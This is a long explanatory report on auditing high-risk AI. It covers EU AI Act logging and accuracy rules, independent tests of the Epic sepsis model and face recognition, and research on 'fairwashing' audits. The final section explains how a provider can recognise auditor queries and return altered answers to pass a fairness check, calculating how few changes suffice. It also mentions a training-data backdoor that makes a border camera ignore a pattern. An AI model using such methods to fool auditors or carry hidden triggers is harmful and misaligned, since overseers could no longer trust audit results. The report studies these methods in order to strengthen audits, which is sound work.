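The provider normally chooses and pays the notified body, much as platforms choose and pay their auditors. But if police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system, a public supervisory authority replaces the notified body. Under the 2026 amendment, the Commission appoints the notified body when a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose AI model, or when the system is part of a very large online platform. The provider still pays, but the Commission can drop a notified body that does poor work.

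That is closer to the Gujarat experiment than anything in the platform audits, because the auditor's next job depends on a regulator. It will probably affect few companies, since the arrangement for companies with their own models excludes regulated products, and biometrics is the only area in Annex III where a notified body may be necessary. For AI inside a very large platform, the amendment also makes the yearly platform audit the first point of entry for any assessment, so the weaknesses of those audits will affect these assessments too.

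### What the logs must record

Article 12 requires every high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These logs are meant to help identify situations in which the system may become dangerous or may have changed substantially, help the provider monitor it after sale, and help the deployer (the organisation that uses it) monitor it in operation.

*Record keeping*, a technical guide from aai-institute, notes that the Act does not specify which data will achieve this. One credit-scoring company might log every input and output, and another might log only errors and restarts. But for remote biometric identification, the Act lists four items that the log must contain.

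Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise. Banks keep their logs with the records that financial law already requires. The provider must keep its technical documentation for ten years, so an auditor who arrives after three years may find the documentation but no logs of what the system did.

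National authorities can demand the logs from a provider. The Act gives people affected by a decision no such right, but they can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in the decision.

### One entry from a border camera

Suppose that in March 2028 a camera system at a ferry terminal compares passengers' faces with a watchlist and reports that one passenger matches. This is remote biometric identification, unlike a passport gate that compares travellers only with their own passports. The log entry might contain the items below. The four marked "yes" come from the list in *Article 12*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

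| Item in the log | Does Article 12 list it? | What an auditor can do with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Period of use: 3 March, 06:00 to 14:00 | Yes | Check whether officers had permission to run the system then |
| Watchlist: version of 2 March | Yes | Check whether the list was out of date |
| The passenger's face image | Yes, because it led to a match | Judge the image quality and repeat the search |
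| Reviewed by officers 212 and 340 | Yes | Check whether trained people reviewed the match |
| Officers' conclusion: wrong person | No | Count false alarms |
| Similarity score 0.81, threshold 0.78 | No | See how close the call was, and whether anyone has moved the threshold |
| Software version 4.2 | No | Repeat the search with the same model |

A careful provider would record all seven, and could argue that the three general purposes of logging require it. But the Act expressly requires only a record of who reviewed the match, not of what they concluded. An auditor with only the four listed items could not tell a correct match from a false alarm. Even the reviewers' names may be missing in border control, where EU or national law can waive the Act's usual requirement that two people confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

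Article 12 also requires the log to contain an image only if it led to a match. If the system fails to recognise someone on the watchlist, none of the required items will show the error, so an auditor cannot use them to calculate how many people the system misses. Fifteen false alarms in a shift would be a good result among 50,000 passengers but a poor one among 500, and the log does not have to include the number of faces scanned.

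The entry doesn't show why the model matched the two faces either. A score of 0.81 means that the model rated them as similar, but the auditor cannot tell from it which features led to the rating, or whether the system makes this mistake more often with darker-skinned passengers. To compare error rates, the auditor would need many entries with known outcomes, or a separate test on people whose identities are known. The auditor must also trust that nobody has altered the log, since Article 12 does not require tamper-evident records.

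In credit scoring, a good log entry would contain the applicant's data, the model version, the score, the lender's cut-off and the decision. An auditor with black-box access could resubmit the data to check that the score stays the same, then change only the postcode to see whether the score changes. But it can take years to learn whether a borrower repays, and a lender not subject to the banks' record-keeping rules may have deleted the entry after six months. If the lender rejected the application, nobody will ever find out whether the applicant would have repaid.

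### Objections on privacy and cost

Logs like these are sensitive. The border log contains the faces of people whom the system wrongly matched, and the credit log contains applicants' finances. Hackers could steal them, and an authority might use them for other purposes.

The Act protects privacy in logs mostly by leaving EU data protection law in force, including the duties to collect no more personal data than necessary and to delete it when it is no longer needed. Article 12 also protects privacy by not requiring images of passengers who match nobody, but without those images an auditor cannot see which matches the system missed. A sensible compromise would be to log the number of faces scanned without keeping the images, and to measure misses in separate tests with volunteers. A lender could replace names in its log with codes and store the key elsewhere, since an auditor rarely needs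 to know who an applicant is, only whether two records concern the same person.

The cost of logging alone is hard to establish. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems, but this covers compliance as a whole. Storage is unlikely to be the main expense. A lender with a million applications a year and five kilobytes per entry would produce five gigabytes a year, which fits on a phone, though continuous video would need far more. The larger costs are probably security and the time staff spend deciding what to record and reading the logs. The 2026 amendment lets smaller companies use a simplified form for technical documentation but does not relax the logging rules for them.

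### Declared accuracy without a minimum

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and maintain it throughout its life. The provider must state that level, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Article 13 also requires the instructions to describe known circumstances that could affect accuracy and, where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups of people. The technical documentation must include dated and signed test reports.

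Neither article sets a minimum accuracy or prescribes a metric, so a provider can pick one that makes its system look good. For example, if 2% of borrowers default, a tool that predicts that nobody will default is 98% accurate.

Lawmakers had a reasonable case for not setting a required accuracy figure. The Act covers systems as different as exam marking and tumour detection, so no single figure could suit them all, and any figure would soon be out of date. But this gives the provider the first say on what "appropriate" accuracy means, much as Meta defined the terms against which its auditor judged it.

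A declared figure is still useful to an auditor because it gives customers, authorities and notified bodies a specific claim to test. Anyone should also be able to look up the declared accuracy of a credit-scoring system, because the EU database will include the instructions for use of most systems on the Annex III list. Police, migration and border systems are exempt from publishing their instructions, so the public will not be able to look up the figure for the ferry terminal's camera.

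Accuracy by ethnicity is harder to check because someone has to know people's ethnicity. The 2026 amendment lets providers and deployers process this data to find and correct bias, but only if other data will not do. They must delete it once they have corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first, and no other party may have access to it. On a literal reading, that would exclude an outside auditor, yet notified bodies are entitled to full access to the provider's data sets where they need it, and the amendment does not resolve this conflict. Once the data is deleted, an auditor who returns two years later may be unable to recalculate the provider's figures.

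Technical standards should make these duties more concrete. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been working on a two-part standard, prEN 18229, which covers logging in the first part and accuracy in the second. Related drafts cover the provider's quality management (*prEN 18286*, from the Greek standards body ELOT) and the conformity assessment (prEN 18285). VDE expects prEN 18285 to specify the kinds of evidence an assessor needs for each requirement.

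In July 2026 lawmakers still described the standards as delayed, and it is unclear how far ahead of December 2027 companies will get the final versions. Even a finished standard will probably prescribe how to measure and report accuracy but let the provider decide what level is acceptable.

### When the auditor comes back

A notified body that has approved a provider's quality management system must then carry out "periodic audits", but the Act sets no interval for them. EU law on medical devices requires such audits at least every 12 months, so that limit will apply to makers of AI-based medical devices but not to makers of biometric systems.

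The notified body makes each visit to check that the provider still follows its approved procedures. It may also retest the AI system but does not have to. The visits could therefore become the kind of controls audit that critics found inadequate for platforms. The notified body gives its report to the provider, and the Act does not require either to publish it. In contrast, applicants in New York and users of the platforms can at least read the audits.

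Certificates last at most four years for biometric systems and five for AI in regulated products, and the notified body can renew them after reassessing the system. Software may change every month, so the Act has separate rules for changes. The provider must tell the notified body about any change that could affect compliance or the system's intended purpose. The notified body then decides whether to add a supplement to the certificate or require a new assessment.

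The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, defines this as a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The rule also applies to providers who assess their own systems, who then also carry out the new assessment.

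Changes that the provider planned and documented in advance do not require a new assessment. For example, a lender's supplier can retrain its model every week if it said from the start that it would do so within stated limits. Otherwise it would need 52 assessments a year, which would be impractical. But a long series of small planned updates could produce a model that behaves quite differently from the one assessed. A sensible notified body would insist on limits for measured performance, such as a maximum error rate for each group, as well as for the retraining procedure.

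Between these checks, the Act relies on post-market monitoring. The provider must collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life, and must report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days. The Commission was supposed to issue a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026, but the amendment replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by September 2027. For hiring, credit and most other uses in Annex III, this monitoring by the provider is the only regular check the Act requires after sale.

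### The model comes last

When a notified body assesses a system, it cannot simply ask for the model. The European Commission's *Annex VII* page sets out the order in which it gets access:

1. It examines the technical documentation and, where necessary, the training, validation and test data.
2. It can ask the provider for more evidence or further tests.
3. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out suitable tests itself.
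4. If it has exhausted all other reasonable means and they have proved insufficient, it can make a reasoned request for the model itself, including the relevant parameters.

In practice, the notified body starts with documentary access and moves on to black-box tests. Only as a last resort does it get white-box access, which lets it inspect the model's internals, including its parameters (the numbers the model learned in training). Even then, EU law on intellectual property and trade secrets applies.

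There are good reasons to be cautious about giving auditors access to a model's parameters. A notified body may assess products from several competitors, and the parameters can be most of what a company has to sell. Someone who stole the parameters of a border camera's model could also test thousands of disguises on a private computer until one worked. Many of the Act's requirements, such as whether a log records the right events, can be checked without this access.

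The main objection is that the notified body must show that its other methods have failed before it can examine the model's internals, and ordinary tests can miss some faults entirely. Suppose someone tampered with the training data so that the border system ignores anyone wearing a particular pattern. Unless the testers happen to try that pattern, no test will reveal the fault. The notified body will then have no grounds to request access, even though examining the internals might help in such a case.

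Supporters of the rule can reply that a provider with unconvincing evidence has a reason to offer access voluntarily, because the notified body must refuse a certificate if the system does not meet the requirements. The provider cannot easily switch to another notified body, since it must declare that it has not applied to any other, and notified bodies must tell each other about refusals. This works if the assessor already has doubts, but a hidden fault may not raise any. A better rule would let the notified body ask for the model whenever the possible harm justified it, under strict security and on the provider's premises if necessary.

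The platform audits show that legal access is not enough. A notified body with access to a model's parameters would also need people who could learn something from them.

Public authorities face similar limits. They can inspect a high-risk system's source code only if they need it to assess compliance and have first tried other checks. The 2026 amendment lets the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, order companies under its supervision to provide access to their AI systems and explain them. The amendment does not require the AI Office to follow Annex VII's sequence of steps when it uses this power, but it leaves unclear whether "access" includes a model's parameters.

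## Independent accuracy tests of closed products: a sepsis alarm and face recognition

Outsiders can learn a lot about a model from its outputs, without seeing its parameters, if they have their own test cases and know the right answers. In this way, researchers at American hospitals have tested a commercial sepsis alarm, and government laboratories in the United States and Britain have tested face recognition software.

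### A sepsis alarm at a Michigan hospital

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the organs, and it is a leading cause of death in hospitals. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want software that detects sepsis before doctors do. More than half of American hospitals and health systems use patient-record software from Epic Systems, which released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Every 15 minutes, the model uses a patient's record to calculate a risk score from 0 to 100, and each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alarm. Epic built the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*.

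Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. An AUROC of 0.8 means that if you pick one patient who develops sepsis and one who does not, the model gives the first patient the higher score 80% of the time.

In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the sepsis alarm on 38,455 stays at their own hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. They measured an AUROC of 0.63. With the threshold set at a score of 6, the alarm went off in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays in which the patient had sepsis.

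By those counts, sepsis occurred in 6.6% of all stays, 12% of stays with an alarm and 5.4% of stays without one, so a doctor could infer very little from the absence of an alarm.

One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis and its onset differently, and that Epic had relied on billing codes alone. Hospitals usually assign these codes after the patient has left, so they are a poor guide to when someone fell ill. The Michigan team required clinical evidence, such as failing organs. It did not accuse Epic of miscalculating.

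### Why seven alarms in eight were false

The study put the model's sensitivity (the share of septic patients it flags) at 33% and its specificity (the share of other patients it correctly leaves alone) at 83%, as Patient Safety Solutions reports. A specificity of 83% may sound respectable. But take 1,000 patients, of whom 7%, or 70, have sepsis. The alarm goes off for 33% of those 70, which is 23 patients. It also goes off for 17% of the other 930, which is 158 patients. Only 23 of the 181 alarms are right, or about one in eight. In general:

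share of correct alarms = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition, and it matters as much as the model does:

| Patients with sepsis | Correct alarms per 1,000 patients | False alarms per 1,000 patients | Share of alarms that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 7 | 167 | 4% |
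| 7% | 23 | 158 | 13% |
| 20% | 66 | 136 | 33% |

The table holds sensitivity and specificity fixed, although in practice they also change from one group of patients to another.

A hospital might accept a rate far below one correct alarm in eight if checking a patient takes a nurse two minutes, because sepsis can kill. The more damaging result was that the alarm identified only 183 septic patients whom doctors had not already given antibiotics in time, or about one in every 38 stays with an alarm. Hospitals buy such software to find these patients.

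Later work helped to explain this. The model did no better than a coin toss when researchers used only data from before patients received treatment or medical tests, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). The original model used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a score that rises after the order can be accurate but useless as an early warning.

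In outside tests, the original model's AUROC also varied between hospitals, from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

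### The second version

Epic released a new version in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that this version uses a different type of model, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients, and that Epic trained it on a clinical definition of sepsis. So the 2021 figures no longer describe Epic's current product.

The largest outside test of the new version covers 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems between 2023 and 2025. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) found AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The old version ran in the background on the same patients and did worse at every site, with AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84. To compare the sites, the researchers chose an alarm threshold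 for each that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | MetroHealth, Cleveland |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
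| Sepsis cases excluded from the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

MetroHealth had the best AUROC, but a smaller share of its alarms were correct than in Oregon because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. The thresholds differ so much that a hospital cannot safely copy another's. At Michigan, an alarm set to Emory's threshold of 37 would have caught fewer than 60% of cases.

Epic advises hospitals to ignore the model's scores in the first hour if the patient has not yet had a blood count, because they are unreliable. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. At Michigan this removed 30 of every 100 septic patients. Catching 60% of the remaining 70 means catching 42 of the original 100.

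The results also depend on what one counts. The figures above treat each visit as one case. If each 15-minute score counts separately, and an alarm is correct only if sepsis follows within four hours, sensitivity at Michigan drops from 60% to 25%, and staff would have to check 69 alarms to find one case. Both calculations are correct. Counting by visit suits a watchlist for the whole stay, while counting by score is closer to the experience of a nurse who is paged repeatedly.

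The alarm could have helped create the sepsis cases it appeared to predict, because an alarm may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the study's definition of sepsis relies on those orders. This problem is hard to avoid when a product is already in use. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after hospitals switched to the new version, which suggests the effect was small. Wong and colleagues also did not test whether the alarm saves lives.

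### What an accuracy report must state

The EU AI Act will require companies to declare the accuracy of high-risk systems. The sepsis studies show that an auditor could do little with a declaration such as "AUROC 0.83". Each item below would have changed how a hospital interpreted such a figure.

| What to state | Why it mattered for the sepsis model |
| --- | --- |
| Population, including who was excluded | The original version's AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 between tests |
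| Definition of the outcome | Epic used billing codes, and the Michigan researchers used clinical criteria |
| Threshold, with sensitivity and the share of correct alarms at that threshold | Catching 60% of cases took a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another |
| Timing, and what counts as one case | The original version did no better than chance before doctors had begun tests or treatment |
| Results for subgroups | Wong and colleagues checked age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found that accuracy mostly followed how common sepsis was in each group |
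| Uncertainty | The 95% interval for the 2021 AUROC was 0.62 to 0.64 |
| Model version | In August 2025, 95 health care organisations used the new version and more than 100 still used the old one |

*Transforming sepsis management*, a review of AI in sepsis care, likewise recommends measuring sensitivity and the share of alarms that are correct at thresholds hospitals would actually use.

The uncertainty interval of 0.62 to 0.64 allows only for chance among patients at one hospital in one year. The differences between hospitals were many times larger. A buyer elsewhere would learn more from the spread of results across ten hospitals than from a very narrow interval at one.

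### The standing face recognition tests

The sepsis studies depended on researchers who happened to take an interest, and the four-site test of the new version appeared more than three years after that version's release. Face recognition, by contrast, has a permanent test, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs free of charge for developers from any country. Each developer may submit a new algorithm every four months.

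Developers send their algorithm as a compiled file that NIST can run but not read (NIST, 2020). NIST runs it on a large collection of photographs, such as police mugshots and pictures from border crossings. It does not share these photographs with developers, so they cannot leave out difficult ones. Because NIST already knows which photographs show the same person, it can count the errors and publish them under the developer's name.

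Some of the tests compare two photographs, as a passport gate does, and others search a database for one face, as police do. In both, the software gives each pair of faces a similarity score and counts pairs above a threshold as matches. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but causes the software to miss more true ones, so either error rate means little without the other.

By March 2026 developers had submitted more than 350 algorithms for the two-photograph test. Even Iris ID's algorithm, which ranked 112th in one category, missed only 1.08% of true matches at a threshold that let through one false match in a million, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. In database searches, one of the best algorithms, from the Japanese company NEC, missed 0.15% in 2024, according to ID Tech's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State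 of the Art* (2024). The leaders change often. In August 2026 the French supplier IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced top results in the latest round.

In *Face Recognition*, a talk by a NIST scientist, Grother (2026) says that a search with a leading recent algorithm will succeed every time if the person is in the database, the stored photograph is not too old and the new one is reasonably good. He put his own 2004 portrait into a database with 12 million other people, and ten algorithms found him even from a 2014 photograph taken in full profile.

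Accuracy depends on the photographs, though. One algorithm from early 2024 missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men when the stored photograph had been taken ten years earlier, at ages 12 to 15. Very small or blurred images can also produce a high similarity score for two different people, so a poor photograph may cause a false match as well as a missed one.

### One threshold, very different error rates

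False match rates differ between demographic groups. In one of Grother's examples, a single threshold gave a false match in one search in 16 for East Asian women and in about one in 1,300 for East European men. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* compares two algorithms on the same photographs. One produced false matches about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for East European women, while with the other, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women.

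Part of such a gap comes from the test database, which contains 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 East European women. False matches are usually with people of similar appearance, so a larger group offers more chances for one. If the rate rises in proportion to the size of the group, the database accounts for a factor of about 3.4. That could explain the whole gap for the second algorithm, but it leaves a factor of about 60 unexplained for the first. The database contains even fewer West African women (10,675), yet the first algorithm's false matches were 19 times as common for them as for East European women.

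NIST has no data on ethnicity, so it uses country of birth as a substitute. It therefore picks countries with little recent immigration from other continents and leaves out places such as France and the United States.

Missed matches and false matches tend to have different causes. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes group differences in missed matches largely to poor photography, such as too little light on dark skin, which a better camera can fix. False matches occur even with perfect photographs, possibly because the developer trained the model on too few faces from a group. NIST can measure the differences between groups precisely, but it cannot tell from the outputs alone which cause applies to a given algorithm.

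### How British police chose a threshold

British police forces use software from the German company Cognitec to search for suspects' faces in the Police National Database, which holds more than 19 million custody photographs. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, commissioned an independent test of the software and published the National Physical Laboratory's report, *Facial Recognition Technologies*, in December 2025.

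The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, plus some police cadets. It placed them among about 180,000 custody photographs with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. With no threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches for someone in the database.

But police often search for people who are not in the database. Without a threshold, the software still returns its closest candidates, all of them wrong. The laboratory ran 3,914 searches for people who were not in the database and counted how often at least one candidate scored above various thresholds.

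| Threshold | Correct person found | False match, all volunteers | False match, white volunteers | False match, Black women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false match rate averaged 2.7%, but it was almost 10% for Black women and only 0.4% for Black men. A breakdown by ethnicity alone would therefore have hidden much of the problem. Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false matches but made the software miss more people. It found 98% of Asian volunteers, 91% of white volunteers and 87% of Black volunteers.

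A false match harms the person whose custody photograph comes up, since police may then treat them as a suspect. The laboratory also calculated the ethnicity and gender of the people wrongly matched if searches followed the mix of arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would make up 9% of the top wrong candidates, although they account for about 1% of the arrests used. White men would make up 29%, compared with 69% of arrests. The laboratory points out that the mix of people police search for can affect the result more than the software's bias.

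Police had known about the bias for more than a year. According to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, forces successfully lobbied to reverse a higher threshold meant to reduce the bias, because they were getting fewer potential suspects. The ICO, the country's data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had not been told about the bias. The APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, said police had used the technology without adequate safeguards.

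The forces' argument has some basis. At least one officer normally looks at the candidates before anyone acts on them, and the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says that all users of the database receive training. A higher threshold also lets some guilty people go unidentified. But Grother notes that people are poor at comparing unfamiliar faces, and he cites wrongful arrests in Michigan and New Jersey that followed false matches. The laboratory did not test the officers, so its results don't show how many false matches they would have caught.

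The test gave the police the information they needed to make an informed choice of threshold. It could not settle how many false leads about Black women are acceptable for one more correct identification. Someone accountable for that decision should have made it openly.

### The tested version and the one in use

These tests worked because outsiders held both the test data and the true answers. A hospital knows which of its patients developed sepsis, and NIST knows whose face is in each photograph. Auditors of hiring software in New York have neither the test data nor the true answers. To mislead NIST, a supplier would have to build software that recognises when NIST is testing it, which is much harder than editing a table of past applicants.

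Repeated testing lets developers adapt to the test somewhat. A developer that submits three algorithms a year can keep whichever changes improved its score, and may slowly fit its algorithms to the kinds of photographs NIST uses. That is a much smaller advantage than having the photographs themselves.

A larger problem is that the tested software may not be what customers use. NIST tests prototypes from developers' laboratories, and according to Grother's slides, a good result is not a certification. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, the British police were using Cognitec's version 5.5, from 2020, when the company was already selling version 5.9. Cognitec's latest NIST results would have been for different software. The National Physical Laboratory avoided this problem by testing the version the police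 used. It has also tested an Idemia algorithm that the Home Office intends to use in a new national service.

The laboratory's photographs were also better than many that police have, because they were in focus and showed the whole face, unlike a typical still from a shop's security camera. The test database was about a hundred times smaller than the real one. If each stored photograph is a separate chance of a false match, the rate of 0.2% at a threshold of 0.85 would rise to about 19% with 19 million photographs. This estimate is rough, because NIST warns that some search algorithms don't behave this way, but it shows why the test results can't be assumed to apply to the police database.

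### What zero failures can prove

At a threshold of 0.90, the laboratory found no false matches at all. How reassuring is that? Suppose that a system fails with probability *p* each time, independently. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is:

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If a system completes *n* trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is about 5%. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the true rate could therefore still be 0.1%, or 1,000 failures in a million uses. To show with the same confidence that failures are rarer than one in a million, an auditor would need about three million trials without one.

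The formula gives an upper limit of about 0.08% for the 3,914 police searches. But those searches used photographs of only 401 people, and several photographs of the same face are not independent trials. If each person counts once, the limit is about 0.75%. An appropriate limit lies between the two and applies only to a database of 180,000 photographs.

Face recognition is unusually easy to test on a large scale because every photograph can be compared with every other. For example, 3,000 photographs of different people give about 4.5 million pairs, although pairs that share a face are not fully independent. Hospitals cannot multiply sepsis cases this way, and Wong and colleagues needed 227,091 visits to collect 7,401 of them.

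The calculation also holds only if the trials resemble real use. It does not account for someone who deliberately looks for failures or plants one in advance, like the hidden pattern in the border camera example.

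## Audits in which the company controls the answers

The hospitals and laboratories that tested sepsis alarms and face recognition ran the software themselves. But many AI systems run only on the company's servers, so an auditor sends queries through an interface and the company returns answers. If the company recognises the auditor's queries, it can answer them differently from everyone else's. Researchers call this "fairwashing" when it makes an unfair system look fair.

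Something similar has reportedly happened at least once. Meta runs a public library of its advertisements, which regulators search for scams. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names Japanese regulators searched for, ran the same searches, and deleted the scam advertisements that came up, which made the library look cleaner.

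### How few altered answers hide a gap

Suppose that a lender's model approves or rejects loan applications, and an auditor submits 100 applications from men and 100 from women. The fairness gap is the difference between the two approval rates:

*d* = (share of men approved) − (share of women approved)

New York's impact ratio divides one rate by the other, but most research on manipulated audits uses the difference between them. The lender passes if this difference, in either direction, is no larger than a tolerance *ε*.

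Say the model approves 60 men and 45 women, and the tolerance is 0.05. The gap is 0.15, so the lender should fail. Each rejected woman whose answer changes to an approval narrows the gap by 0.01. Ten altered answers, or 5% of the total, are therefore enough for a pass. In general, the number of altered answers *m* must be at least:

*m* ≥ (|*d*| − *ε*) × (size of the smaller group)

The size of the smaller group matters because each member has more effect on that group's approval rate. With 180 men and 20 women and the same approval rates, two altered answers would hide the gap. The federal four-fifths rule would be just as easy to manipulate with the original 100 men and 100 women. The impact ratio is 45/60 = 0.75, and three altered answers would raise it to the 0.8 threshold.

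An auditor could publish this number next to the gap. Readers would then know how much a pass depends on the company's honesty.

### Why more queries do not help

Suppose an auditor sends the same 200 applications to two lenders. Lender A's model approves 60 of the men and 55 of the women, and A reports its answers honestly. Lender B's model approves 60 men and 45 women, but B sends the auditor the same answers as A. An auditor who relies only on these answers must reach the same verdict on both lenders, and so cannot catch B without also accusing A. Sending two million queries would not change this, because B can match A's answers to those as well.

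Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, prove a general version of this result. Let *h* be the model that serves ordinary users, *g* the model that answers the auditor, and *Q* the auditor's queries. For any test *T* of the answers, and any *g* that meets the fairness threshold:

P(*T* accuses, given *g*(*Q*), when users get *h*) = P(*T* accuses, given *g*(*Q*), when users get *g*)

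When the company controls the answers in an audit, a test is no more likely to catch a dishonest company than to accuse an honest one. For example, a test that wrongly accuses 5% of honest companies will catch only 5% of dishonest ones.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The auditor has a single interface and sees only the answers.
- The company can recognise the auditor's queries and knows what the auditor is measuring.
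- The company can give any answers it likes, and at least one set of answers would pass.
- The auditor has no outside knowledge of what the answers should be.

Despite this result, such audits still have some value. A company has no reason to fake a failure, so a failed audit is believable even though a pass is in doubt.

### Models that can fit anything

A company might also answer honestly during the audit and change its model afterwards. The auditor can guard against this by repeating the old queries, which forces the new model to give the same answers. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) asked how much the gap could still change.

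The answer depends on the model's capacity, roughly its ability to fit any pattern of answers. Suppose that the lender serves 10,000 men and 10,000 women, and the auditor has queried 1,000 of each. A model with unlimited capacity could keep those answers, approve every other man and reject every other woman, or do the reverse. The possible values of the gap then span a range of:

2 − (0.1 + 0.1) = 1.8

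The range can be at most 2 wide, from −1 to 1, so the audit has ruled out very little. Choosing the queries cleverly doesn't help, because the range depends only on the share of each group that the auditor queries. For such models, no strategy gives a better guarantee than random sampling.

Real models have limited capacity, so the researchers tested 500 configurations of four common model types on three datasets of 395 to 22,268 people. Models with more capacity were harder to audit. On the two larger datasets, the most accurate configurations were easy to audit, so a company that only wants an accurate model will cause few problems. But choosing the configuration that was hardest to audit usually lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The experiments did not include language models, which have far more capacity.

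Godinot and colleagues conclude that regulators need more than black-box access, and in one experiment internal access helped reveal altered answers. Auditors without internal access have to remove one of the other assumptions.

### Knowing the right answers

An auditor who knows the right answers can look for signs of cheating by checking the company's accuracy. Suppose the auditor knows which of the 200 loan applicants would repay. A dishonest company that alters answers to close the gap often makes some of them wrong, so its answers may be suspiciously inaccurate.

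In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues studied an auditor who collects a private set of cases with known answers and accuses the company if its error rate on these cases exceeds a limit. They proved that this data must stay secret. If the company knows what the auditor expects, it can pick answers that are fair and plausible, so a public benchmark offers no protection.

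A company can cheat even when the audit data is secret, because the auditor has to tolerate some honest mistakes. If a good lending model misjudges 15% of applicants, a fair auditor might allow an error rate of up to 20%, which would leave enough room for the ten altered answers in the example. In simulated audits using US census records and photographs of celebrities, a company could hide a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points. Sending up to 5,000 queries reduced the gap it could hide almost to zero for an easy task, judging whether a celebrity was smiling, but not for harder ones.

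The method also fails if the auditor's own data shows no gap between the groups, because the auditor then expects fair answers and can't detect faked ones. For rejected loan applicants, nobody has the right answers, because nobody knows whether they would have repaid.

### A second source of answers

The auditor can also compare the audit answers with those that ordinary users get. The simulated accounts that Solarova and colleagues proposed for testing platforms could be used to collect the users' answers. If the same query should always get the same answer, a single mismatch is enough to show that the company gave the auditor altered answers.

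Usually the two sources don't line up so neatly. An audit interface might list each applicant's gender, while the public application form asks only for a name. The auditor then has to guess gender from first names, and some guesses will be wrong even if the company is honest. (New York forbids its auditors to guess sex or race, so this version could not be used there.)

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, whose paper contains the impossibility proof, simulated such an audit with census data on income. Their guesses from names were right 94.2% of the time, so an honest company would produce about seven mismatches in 127 comparisons. The auditor accuses the company only if there are clearly more mismatches than that. With 750 queries, 127 of them used for comparisons, the auditor caught a cheating company 70% of the time. The company had altered 32% of the negative answers for women, the least that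 made it look fair. That figure has to come from the simulation, because the paper's general formula gives a negative number for any fairness threshold below 1. Using more queries for comparisons would catch more cheating but leave fewer for measuring the gap.

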